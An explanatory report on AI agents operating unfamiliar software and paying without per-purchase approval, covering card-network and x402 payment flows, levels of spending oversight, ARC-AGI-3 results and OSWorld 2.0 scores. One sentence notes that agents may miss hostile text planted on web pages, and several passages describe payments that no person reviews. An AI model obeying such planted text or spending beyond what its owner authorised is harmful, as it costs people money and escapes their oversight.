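# Autonomous AI agents using unfamiliar tools and making payments without oversight

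## What it means for an AI agent to use a new tool and pay on its own

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. A chatbot can tell someone which trains run on Friday, while an agent can open the railway's website, pick a seat and, if someone has given it a means of payment, buy the ticket. To do this, it has to use software it may never have seen before, since shops and suppliers often build their own. It also has to complete a payment, sometimes without anyone checking it first.

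The card networks Visa and Mastercard and the payment processor Stripe have already designed card credentials for agents, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started x402, a protocol by which software pays for a single web request. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay", in which a person gives an agent a goal with conditions rather than an instruction for each payment. For example, the goal might be to buy the latest book on some subject when it comes out, at the best price on any platform. In practice, according to the note, people usually still review and finalise the purchase.

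### How an agent acts

Suppose a company asks an agent to renew a software licence on a supplier's portal that the agent has never seen. The agent works in a loop. The model receives a description of the current screen and chooses an action, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. So the agent logs in, clicks on "Subscriptions", finds nothing there about renewal, goes back and tries "Billing". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research up to August 2026, says a harness can include the list of available actions, memory, retry rules, login credentials, cost limits and approval gates.

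The loop can fail in many places. The model can pick the wrong intermediate goal, fill in a field incorrectly, miss that a page is incomplete or contains hostile text, lose track of what it has done, or stop too early. Zhu and Cai therefore treat any result as a property of the whole configured system, which they write as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing H can change the outcome even if M stays the same. Whether an agent pays on its own therefore depends mostly on its harness and the payment service behind it. The same model can need a person's approval to pay in one product and control a funded wallet in another.

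On the supplier's portal, the agent uses the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, which is called computer use. An agent can also use a programming interface, where software sends a request that names an operation and its details, such as renewing a specific licence number for twelve months. The service can check who sent the request, reject it if it is malformed, log it and return a structured answer. With a screen, the agent has to find the right button and then infer from the next page whether the click worked. However, the agent can reach more services through a screen, because many that people use every day offer no programming interface to outsiders.

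Whether an agent works through the screen or a programming interface seems to matter less for success than it once did. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared the two with the same model, inputs and software operations. Their scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the screen was ahead in two of four competitions. The choice can still affect cost. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), one model's tasks cost an average of $3.97 through web pages and $1.22 through a terminal, where the agent types commands. Success also depends on the form of the programming interface. With a second model, agents limited to a fixed set of narrow tools succeeded on 32.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% for agents with a terminal.

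### Degrees of unfamiliarity

An unfamiliar tool is software or an interface that did not appear in the agent's training and that the agent has not used before. Outsiders can rarely verify whether a tool appeared in a commercial model's training, and tools can be unfamiliar to very different degrees, so a claim that an agent used "new" software means little without an explanation of what was new.

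The mildest case of an unfamiliar tool is a familiar program after an update has moved its buttons and renamed its menus. Most tests of computer use keep the interface fixed and compare agents. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) instead varies the interface and keeps the task, the agent and the automatic checker fixed, which is the design needed to measure the effect of such changes.

Doing a familiar task in an unfamiliar app is harder for an agent. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 task templates and 52 Android apps. Setting an alarm for 6 p.m., for example, counts as the same task in any clock app, and a program checks at the end whether an enabled alarm for that time exists. Eleven agents given only the instruction succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the apps of an older, widely used benchmark and on 27.3% in other apps of the same kind. On the tasks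 taken from that benchmark, the success rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 29 percentage points lower in the other apps. Five of the agents also tried the tasks with a list of intermediate goals that applied to any app. This raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five, which suggests that the agents mainly struggled to find and use the controls. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because there were only 11 original apps, success varied widely from app to app, and some of the new apps may be harder to operate. The models are also no longer the newest.

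Some new tools come with documentation that an agent can read before using them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to services, presents each tool by its name and a formal list of the arguments it accepts, usually with a description. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents the same operations through this protocol and through a command line, and found that the choice of interface could substantially change both their behaviour and the cost. It also cites earlier findings that a tool's name, description or place in the list affects whether an agent picks it.

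The hardest environment is one with no instructions, where the agent has to discover what each action does by trying it. This wastes a few moves in a game, but a trial click on a checkout page may place an order.

The supplier's portal counts as a new application because the agent has not seen it before. It is a fairly easy one, since the agent's training almost certainly included many descriptions of login pages, billing menus and card forms. If the supplier publishes a documented programming interface, the task becomes using a new tool with a manual.

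### A card payment, step by step

Any purchase passes through roughly the same stages. A person or program chooses the item, and the buyer needs a credential to pay with. Authentication establishes who is giving the instruction, authorisation approves the payment, and settlement moves the money. A dispute may follow. Davidovic and Tourpe want to confine the model's reasoning to the early stages and have fixed rules govern authorisation and settlement, because a model can give different answers to the same input, which a payment system must not do. The main risk they see is an adaptive system making irreversible payments without proper checks.

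Card payments increasingly use a payment token, a substitute for the card number, as the credential. *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024), from EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, explains that a token works only within set limits, such as on one device or at one merchant. These limits make a stolen token of little use to a thief.

Visa describes how an agent makes a purchase. The cardholder first enrols a card, proves their identity to the bank that issued it, and creates a passkey, a cryptographic key held on their device. Visa then issues a token bound to that agent. Once the agent has found the item, the cardholder confirms the purchase instruction with the passkey. This is the main point at which the process waits for a person. The agent next requests a payment credential for one amount at one merchant, and Visa checks the request against the confirmed instruction.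 Visa also requires the agent to be on its register and validates the agent's digital signature at this step. The agent enters the credential in the merchant's checkout form or sends it through a programming interface. When the merchant requests authorisation, Visa compares that request with the credential it issued. The cardholder's bank then approves or declines the payment, and the banks settle later.

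An agent filling in a checkout form has to both use an unfamiliar tool and make a payment. Even with a valid credential, it can type the credential into the wrong field or order two of an item instead of one.

Stripe's shared payment token has similar limits. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the token specifies a seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time, never reveals the card number, and stops working if the agent revokes it. In one checkout flow that Stripe documents, too, the buyer enters card details and approves before the agent obtains the token.

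Cardholders can dispute a payment through their bank, which passes the dispute to the merchant's card processor and then to the merchant (Visa, 2019). The merchant either accepts the dispute and pays the amount, or rejects it and sends supporting documents. Merchants can also issue ordinary refunds, including for payments made with a shared payment token. A card payment is therefore reversible in principle, though the buyer may lose the dispute. In the United States, it is an open legal question whether a purchase that an agent made against its instructions counts as unauthorised, as the lawyers Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues point out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*.

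### An x402 payment, step by step

The x402 protocol takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", a standard web server reply. In the sequence Coinbase describes, the agent first requests something, such as a weather forecast, and the server replies with a price, a recipient and the accepted forms of payment. A sample quote in the x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes* is for a tenth of a cent in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent's wallet signs a payment and sends the request again with the signature attached. A third party, the facilitator, verifies the signature for the server. The server does the work, the facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain, and the server delivers the forecast. Settlement takes about a second.

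No step in this sequence requires a person's approval. The documentation for Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase launched, includes the line "No human approval needed." People are involved earlier, when they fund the wallet and perhaps cap its spending, or when a developer adds an approval step to the harness. The signature protects against changes to the amount, recipient, network or expiry, since any such change makes it invalid, but it doesn't protect against an agent signing for the wrong thing. Coinbase runs a directory where agents can find paid services, but tells buyers to treat it as "a catalog, not an endorsement".

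Under x402's two basic schemes, a fixed price and a charge up to an agreed maximum, a payment can't be reversed once it has settled. The buyer can't dispute it through a bank and gets the money back only if the seller sends it. Another scheme, auth-capture, provides for refunds, so whether a payment is final depends on the scheme. The buyer can also pay twice if settlement is slow and the agent retries by signing a new payment while the first is still pending.

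Blockchain payments are attractive for small, frequent purchases. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) observe that card networks authorise each payment separately, which is a poor fit for a task with hundreds of tiny charges. They also list as an unsolved problem that a payment can go through correctly even when the service it buys is useless. A buyer who paid by card could dispute the charge.

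### Who approves the payment

Under per-purchase approval, a person confirms each payment before it happens. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes the agent wallet that Stripe launched under its Link brand. The agent files a spend request with an explanation, and it receives a one-time card or a token only after the owner gets a notification and approves the request. How well the owner can check the request depends partly on the quality of that explanation, which the agent itself wrote.

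With delegated spending, a person sets limits in advance and the agent pays within them without asking again. Mastercard describes its tokens for agents this way, including for recurring payments. Such limits are harder to enforce than they sound, because a cap on each payment doesn't limit how many payments the agent makes. EMVCo (2026) has proposed handling recurring purchases and cumulative budgets with a shared record of what the consumer authorised, which the parties to a card payment could check and update.

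In the loosest arrangement, the agent holds a working card or wallet, nobody has set a spending cap, and nobody reviews the payments afterwards. Even then, the card's credit line or the wallet's balance limits the loss.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an April survey of security in commerce by agents, draw the line at the individual transaction. Their autonomous financial agent is a system powered by one or more language models that meets four conditions:

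1. it keeps assets or payment credentials over time;
2. it plans and executes transactions independently;
3. it needs no human approval for each transaction;
4. it interacts with outside systems such as payment networks or other agents.

This excludes tools that wait for a person's confirmation, trading programs that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that only advise. An agent using Link's wallet as launched fails the third condition, however capable it is. The survey also grades autonomy from level 0, where the agent only advises, to level 3, where people set goals and constraints but no one oversees individual transactions. Delegated spending is mostly level 2, where the agent acts within a policy and people periodically review the results. Spending with no limit or review goes beyond level 3, which still assumes constraints. "Without oversight" can describe either delegated spending within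 a policy or spending with no limit or review, and an open card is much riskier than a $50 weekly budget.

### Ability, reliability and permission

Suppose the agent finds the right page, chooses twelve months and pays to renew the licence. That one success is enough to show that it can do so on this portal with this harness.

An agent's reliability depends on how often it succeeds. If it succeeds nine times in ten and its failures are independent, the chance that it renews eight licences in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a set of service tasks, as evidence that a system that sometimes completes a task can look much worse once it has to succeed on every repeat. Reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. If the portal's form defaults to 50 seats, the company has 40 employees and the agent doesn't change the default, the licence is renewed but the company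 overpays. A test that checks only for an active licence will miss that error.

Permission depends on other people's decisions. The company may require a manager's approval above $500, the token may be valid only at another seller, or the supplier may bar automated logins. An agent that stops at any of these may still be capable of finishing the renewal, and a careless agent has all the permission it needs if the company card is on file.

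## Tests of whether agents can learn an interface they have never seen

Testing whether an agent can work an unfamiliar tool requires an interface the model doesn't already know. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of AI, built 135 such interfaces as small games and launched them as ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The score depends on how much an agent has to try out before it understands the controls. This is relevant to payments because trial clicks are what make an unfamiliar checkout risky, although the games look nothing like a supplier's portal and involve no purchases.

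### Games without instructions

In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then cover only how to reply. For example, one key might turn a shape, and the level might end when the shape fits a gap. The player can learn this only by trying the controls and watching what changes.

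Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that a model's training data would help as little as possible. A player needs only basic notions, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Random key presses should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, except for some of the easy first levels.

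About ten members of the public tried each game once, at a test centre in San Francisco, with no more guidance than a model gets. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and this is all it means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. Most attempts by people fail. In the data accompanying ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which cover the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

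### How the score penalises trial and error

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. It ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they took, and picks the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. If that person took *h* actions and the agent took *a*, the formula in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* is:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

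Suppose four people completed the fourth level of a five-level game, in 14, 18, 20 and 31 actions. The baseline is 20. An agent spends 20 actions finding out what the keys do and another 20 solving the level, so it scores (20/40)² = 0.25. Later levels count for more, and the fourth has four times the weight of the first, or 4/15 of the whole game. The agent earns 0.25 × 4/15, about 6.7 points out of 100, while a player at the baseline would earn 26.7. An agent that needed only 16 actions would get (20/16)² = 1.56, which the cap reduces to 1.15. If the agent never finishes the fifth level, its score for the game can't exceed 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it used on the earlier levels. The final result is the average over all games.

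Trial and error lowers the score sharply because exploratory moves count as much as purposeful ones, and the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline loses three quarters of the credit. ARC Prize also stops official runs at five times the human count, so an agent that keeps pressing keys until something works usually gets nothing for the level. The model can reason for as long as it likes between moves, since only moves that reach the game count. Counting actions but not reasoning is a sensible way to score an agent that can make payments.

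In *momom2's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer momom2 argues that the scoring guarantees people a high score, punishes anything below human level and is nearly a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best human. The last claim seems overstated, because the baseline is the median finisher (ARC Prize originally used the second-best) and an agent that needs a quarter more actions than the baseline still scores 64%. But momom2 is right to be suspicious of the launch headline, which compared 100% for people with less than 1% for AI. The human figure means that at least one person finished each game, while the AI figure measures how efficiently a model played all of them.

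### GPT-6 Astra's result

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The best model when the benchmark launched had scored 0.5%. But Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It shows the model the game and carries forward only the notes the model writes, so anything it worked out but didn't write down is lost at the next move. Astra's best score with this harness was 62.7%. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. Astra scored 99.9% with it.

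Those two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra therefore did much better with the Provider Adapter at its lowest setting than with the standard harness at its highest, which suggests that its main trouble with the standard harness was retaining what it had learned. The Provider Adapter also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 a run compared with $26,000 to $50,000. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so small differences such as 98.6% against 99.9% probably mean little.

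Neither harness contains hints about the games, which matters because people can build much of the solution into a harness. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at a few of the public games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

Astra kept notes on objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra wrote down each control's coordinates and effect, and then plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Once it had written a rule this way, it could work out a sequence of moves in its notes before making any of them.

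This fits with how few moves Astra needed. In the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human who completed the level on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss a game's rules or to grasp them and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more exploratory moves than people even after it started winning.

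ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so these results shouldn't be compared with theirs. However, an agent working on a company's computer would often have them.

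### Learning real software

The games have at most seven kinds of action, whereas a word processor has hundreds of functions, many of them behind menus and icons. An agent has to recognise the right one and click on it accurately. Three studies from 2026 began with agents that did badly on such software and tried three different remedies.

Liu, Wang and colleagues redesigned the interface (*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Yoon, Park and colleagues gave the agent the software's user manual (*Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, 2026). In a paper from an overlapping group, Liu, Wang and colleagues let the agent explore the program beforehand (*OSExpert*, 2026).

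| Remedy | Agent | Software | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned interface | Qwen3-VL-8B | UI-Verse | 13% | 59% |
| Redesigned interface | OpenCUA-7B | UI-Verse | 12% | 54% |
| Redesigned interface | Agent-S3 with GPT-5.4-Mini | UI-Verse | 21% | 61% |
| Manual and practice | UI-TARS-1.5 (7B) | Slack | 27% | 49% |
| Manual and practice | EvoCUA (8B) | Slack | 33% | 51% |
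| Exploration beforehand | Qwen3-VL-8B | Tableau | 0% | 25% |
| Exploration beforehand | Qwen3-VL-8B | MiniWord | 0% | 37% |

Most of these models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and anyone can run them on a single graphics processor. They are far weaker than Astra, so their success rates are better evidence of what makes an interface hard to learn than of what the best agents can do now.

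**Interface design.** UI-Verse is a set of interfaces to software with the same 63 functions, such as bold text and page breaks. The baseline versions already follow a standard checklist for making software easy for people to use. The revised versions keep important information visible, leave controls in the same place, provide an explicit button for each step forward or back, and offer instructions that an agent can easily find and follow. In one baseline version, for example, the user has to drag a picture to rotate it, while the revised version has rotation controls.

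With all four changes, success rose by 40 to 46 percentage points, and the agents took half to two thirds as long. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the instructions alone raised success from 3% to 38%. People who compared screenshots of the versions mostly rated them equally usable. An interface that is clear to people can therefore be nearly unusable for an agent, perhaps because the agent sees only occasional screenshots and misses a status message that appears only while the mouse hovers over an icon. The researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts they had changed, so the gain across a whole application would likely be smaller.

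In the study by Yoon and colleagues, a program searches the manual for the five sections most relevant to a task. A larger model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, reads them with the first screenshot and writes a plan for the agent to follow. The researchers also turned the manual into practice tasks and trained the agent on its own attempts. They tested Slack, a workplace messaging service, and five programs from OSWorld, a widely used set of computer tasks. The gains were smaller on the OSWorld programs, where UI-TARS-1.5 went from 37% to 47% and EvoCUA from 48% to 54%.

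On the spreadsheet tasks, the researchers tested practice and plans from the manual separately and together. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded on 14.5% of tasks with neither, 14.9% with only practice, 25.5% with only the plans, and 34.0% with both. Even with a manual from 2010, eleven years older than the one they normally used, it succeeded on 25.5%.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the manual. When the planner received five random sections instead of the relevant ones, the agent still succeeded on 27.7% of the 47 tasks, only about three tasks fewer than with the relevant sections. Oddly, sections ranked just below the top five gave no benefit. Some of the improvement probably comes from having a larger model make a plan. In one case, the unaided agent repeated the same three clicks 16 times until it ran out of steps. It needed seven steps with a plan written without the manual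 and five with a plan written using it.

The Slack figures are less certain because a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged success from the last five screenshots of each attempt. A similar judge the researchers used in training agreed with OSWorld's exact checks in only 80% of cases. Adapting to a new program took an average of 47 hours on three high-end processors, which would be reasonable for software a company uses every day but not for a shop an agent visits once.

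OSExpert's agent explores a program without being given a task. It opens the program, lists the controls it can see and tries them one by one, following each menu to its end before starting the next. To return to an earlier point, it restarts the program and repeats the clicks that led there. A second component judges whether each attempt worked. Successful procedures go into a library, as do those that still fail after a limited number of retries.

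The researchers tried this on Tableau, a data visualisation program, and on MiniWord, a text editor that they built with unusual layouts and icons. Five existing agents, including OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview and Agent-S3 with GPT-5, succeeded on 0% to 6% of tasks in these two programs. They misread icons, repeated the same steps or kept guessing. After exploring, the OSExpert agent reached 25% and 37%. It took 41 seconds per task in MiniWord, about as long as a practised person, while Agent-S3 took over ten minutes. It saved much of this time by giving up early on tasks that matched a recorded failure, which is also useful in an agent that handles money.

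These percentages aren't comparable with ARC-AGI-3 scores. OSExpert's agent can click on everything without penalty before it starts its tasks, so the interface is no longer new to it by then. ARC-AGI-3 counts every exploratory move against the agent.

Newer systems also learn software in advance. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes Agent S4, a system that practises on invented tasks and builds its own tools and guidance. With these, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long everyday tasks. Agent S4 had seen none of the test's tasks while building the tools and guidance.

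The best result on newly written software comes from *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. Its two researchers wrote four programs, including a viewer for walking through a 3D scene and a tool for marking objects in videos. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash operated them by mouse and keyboard, using the same harness throughout and instructions for each program. The resulting entries came first, second, third and sixth in four research competitions. The researchers designed the programs for the agents, and specialised models inside the software did part of the work, such as tracing an object's outline after a click. Even so, these placings are evidence against the idea that agents generally fail on unfamiliar screens.

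### How anyone can know that an interface is new

All of these results depend on the interface being new to the model, and the studies support this to very different degrees.

ARC Prize has the strongest case that its games are new to the agents it tests. It wrote the games itself and keeps the test games private. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. Companies whose models take the test must agree not to retain any data from it. ARC Prize accepts that games may still leak over time, because they pass through the companies' servers, so it watches for a shrinking gap between scores on public and private games. That gap is a little hard to interpret because the launch report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the current testing policy describes them as harder.

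A more serious worry is that a company could train a model on thousands of imitation games. The earlier ARC tests, which used coloured grids stored as numbers, offer a precedent. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the right number for a colour in its reasoning, although it had not been given the code. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen plenty of ARC data. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from preparing for ARC-AGI-3 specifically, but this is hard without seeing a model's training data. The particular games were very likely new to Astra, but it is much less certain that this kind of game was.

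MiniWord and the UI-Verse interfaces are new because researchers built them, but the tasks are familiar, since any model's training data covers making text bold and inserting a table. The case for Tableau being unfamiliar rests on the OSExpert paper's judgement that the program rarely appears in the training of computer-use agents. Yoon and colleagues chose Slack because several common benchmarks don't include it, but they acknowledge that they don't know how much of it was in their models' training data. They also warn that the OSWorld tasks may already be in the training data. The agents' low starting scores on Slack could be due to unfamiliarity or to the difficulty of the tasks.

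It is getting harder to show that an interface is new to an agent as developers train on more software. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent on a deliberately broad range of common desktop applications and their functions. In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated software automatically, producing 182 applications in twelve categories and a test of 120 tasks. They then used recordings from these applications to train agents. Building new software is the most convincing way to guarantee novelty, but it stops working once the software enters a training set. Training on 182 generated applications also gives an agent a lot of practice at encountering generated applications in general.

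This may not matter much for the company that has a licence to renew, because its supplier's portal is conventional. It matters more for predicting what the agent will do on a page that works in an unusual way.

### From closed games to live software

ARC Prize warns against reading too much into Astra's score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organisation writes that they do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". It regards the result as meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

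There is still a decent argument that the ability carries over to ordinary software, because the games lack nearly everything that makes such software easy to use. A checkout page has words on its buttons and follows conventions the model has seen many times, and the user has stated the goal. An agent that can work out the rules of a wordless game in fewer moves than most successful players should be able to find renewals under "Billing" without much difficulty.

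The argument is weaker where live software behaves differently from a game. Nothing in ARC-AGI-3 changes until the player moves, so the model can think for any length of time. In a real online shop, the price may change or the session may expire while the model is thinking. OSExpert's method depends even more on the software staying the same, because the agent returns to an earlier point by restarting the program and repeating its clicks. OSExpert's developers list changing layouts, frequent new versions and unexpected pop-ups among the unsolved problems.

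Live software can also hide facts that an agent can't infer from the screen. The games have hidden rules, but a player can discover everything it needs by playing. If a payment page freezes after the agent presses "Pay", the agent can't tell from the page whether the payment went through, and, as with a slow x402 payment, trying again may mean paying twice. A game also confirms success by moving on to the next level, whereas a shop confirms an order for 50 seats the same way as an order for 40, so the confirmation doesn't show whether the agent bought the right number.

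The biggest difference is probably how much harm a mistake can do. Many of the games have an undo key, and a bad move does no more harm than any other wasted move. Astra averaged half as many actions as the median human, which is good for a buyer because it means fewer trial clicks. But an average over harmless moves is weak evidence of how often an agent would make a move it can't undo. Yoon and colleagues recommend restricting permissions and requiring the user to confirm sensitive actions, and say their results don't establish that such agents are safe to use without restrictions.

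The difference between Astra's 99.9% and the 0% to 6% on Tableau and MiniWord should not be attributed entirely to real software, because the agents with the low scores ran on much weaker models and none of the software studies here tested Astra. Given how Gemini Flash coped with four newly written programs, a current leading model would probably do far better on MiniWord than those agents did. These tests give less reason for confidence about an unfamiliar checkout, because pressing the wrong button in them could not lose anyone's money.

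## Tests of long tasks in everyday software

To renew a software licence, an agent may have to look up last year's invoice, count the employees who still use the program, read the company's spending rules, and notice a message from the finance department halfway through. The most detailed evidence on how agents handle work like this comes from OSWorld 2.0, the successor to a test that agents had largely solved by mid-2026.

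### Why two-minute tasks were misleading

The first OSWorld tests agents on short tasks in ordinary desktop programs. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. Tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs. As of August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, lists the best agent at 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

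Such scores are a poor guide to longer work. Suppose an agent gets each two-minute piece of a job right 97% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of getting 48 pieces in a row right, or 96 minutes of work, is 0.97⁴⁸, about 23%. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks of about that length. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on the first OSWorld, completed 20.6% of them.

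Task length only partly explains how difficult the tasks were for agents. Of the tasks a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for agents. Some of the others required reacting to a moving screen or judging how an edited video looked, which people do almost without thinking.

### What OSWorld 2.0 adds

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The agent gets a real desktop with programs such as LibreOffice, as well as 31 websites that the researchers host, including an email inbox, a bank, a team chat and an expense system. Because the researchers host the sites, every attempt starts from the same records and a program can inspect the result.

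Many of the sites are renamed copies of well-known services, such as MailHub for Gmail and VaultBank for Chase's online bank. Like the supplier's portal, they are new sites of a familiar kind. The difficulty comes mostly from the work rather than the interface, which makes OSWorld 2.0 a very different test from the wordless games of ARC-AGI-3.

In ten of the tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. The agent can also question a simulated user, played by a language model that is given only a fixed set of facts about the task. Six tasks require the agent to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask about it.

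The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, such as whether a form contains the right amount. The partial score is the average credit earned for these checkpoints, and the strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent passed all of them. Programs grade most checkpoints, and language models judge the rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score.

### The expense claim

One task asks the agent to claim back the costs of a conference and of a talk at Stanford University. The receipts are in the inbox, the charges are in the bank account, and the agent has to follow travel guidelines. Yuan and colleagues describe one attempt in detail.

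The agent first read the guidelines, which assign an account code to each type of expense. It then searched the inbox for the conference registration, the flight tickets and two Airbnb receipts. One receipt listed four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99. It opened an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appeared nowhere else. In the bank account, it filtered the transactions by "Travel" and found two flights and two stays to compare with the receipts. It wrote a short program to assemble three supporting documents, filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver, and submitted the claim at step 492.

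The attempt earned 76% of the credit but failed under the strict score, because the agent had entered a wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the supporting documents. The expense system had still accepted the claim and given it a number, so anyone who looked only at the final screen would have thought the job was done.

The agent read a bank account in this task but moved no money. In the other financial tasks that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail, the agent also makes no payment. It fills in a purchase order in one and stops at a hotel's checkout page in another. These tasks test only the work surrounding a payment, where many money errors begin.

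### Scores at launch and since

The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, finished about 22 of the 108 tasks, a strict score of 20.6%, and earned 54.8% of the available credit, its partial score, at about $72 a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 48.9%, but their strict scores were 13.0% and 18.2%. None of the four models in a breakdown by task length completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which take a person more than about two and three-quarter hours.

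The strict score is the better guide for purchases, because an order with the right product, address and delivery date but the wrong quantity could earn most of the partial credit. However, a missing image in an attachment counts the same as a wrong amount under the strict score, so neither score measures how often agents make mistakes with money.

Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard of later results. They come from different companies under different conditions, and these are the most informative ones:

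| Agent or model | Run by | Strict score | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% | June version |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | Version not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August version, Meta's harness |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | Version not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not listed | 69.2% | August version, offline subset, best of three runs |
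| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% | August version, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | August version, modified tasks and grading |

Within a few months, the best strict score rose from about a fifth of the tasks to nearly a third, or to 41.7% if Fable 5.1's run is counted. Anthropic states that it modified tasks and grading for that run. The changes may have repaired faulty tasks or made the test easier, and readers can't tell which from the score. Steel.dev excludes the run and gives 32.0% as the best strict score.

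Part of the rise may also have come from changes to the test, since the August version had different tasks and grading. Yuan and colleagues had published the tasks, the websites and recordings of agents at work, so developers could have practised on them. Still, most of the improvement is probably real, because Snorkel AI, a data company that helped to build the benchmark, ran Opus 5 independently of Anthropic and got a partial score within about two points of Anthropic's 70.6%.

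OpenAI and Google reported results for only the offline subset of the tasks, which doesn't seem to make a large difference. OpenAI measured Opus 5 at 70.2% on the subset, close to Anthropic's figure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% at its launch and 65.7% in a later run on the subset. The missing strict scores are a bigger problem, because a higher partial score doesn't guarantee more finished tasks. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Snorkel AI's run of Opus 5 but a lower strict score.

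GPT-6 Astra was also faster. In a simulation that included delays, it took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finishing sooner could reduce the risk that a price changes or a session expires while the agent works.

Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both have scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks whose outcomes a program or reviewer can verify. For version 1.1, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* gives pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4.

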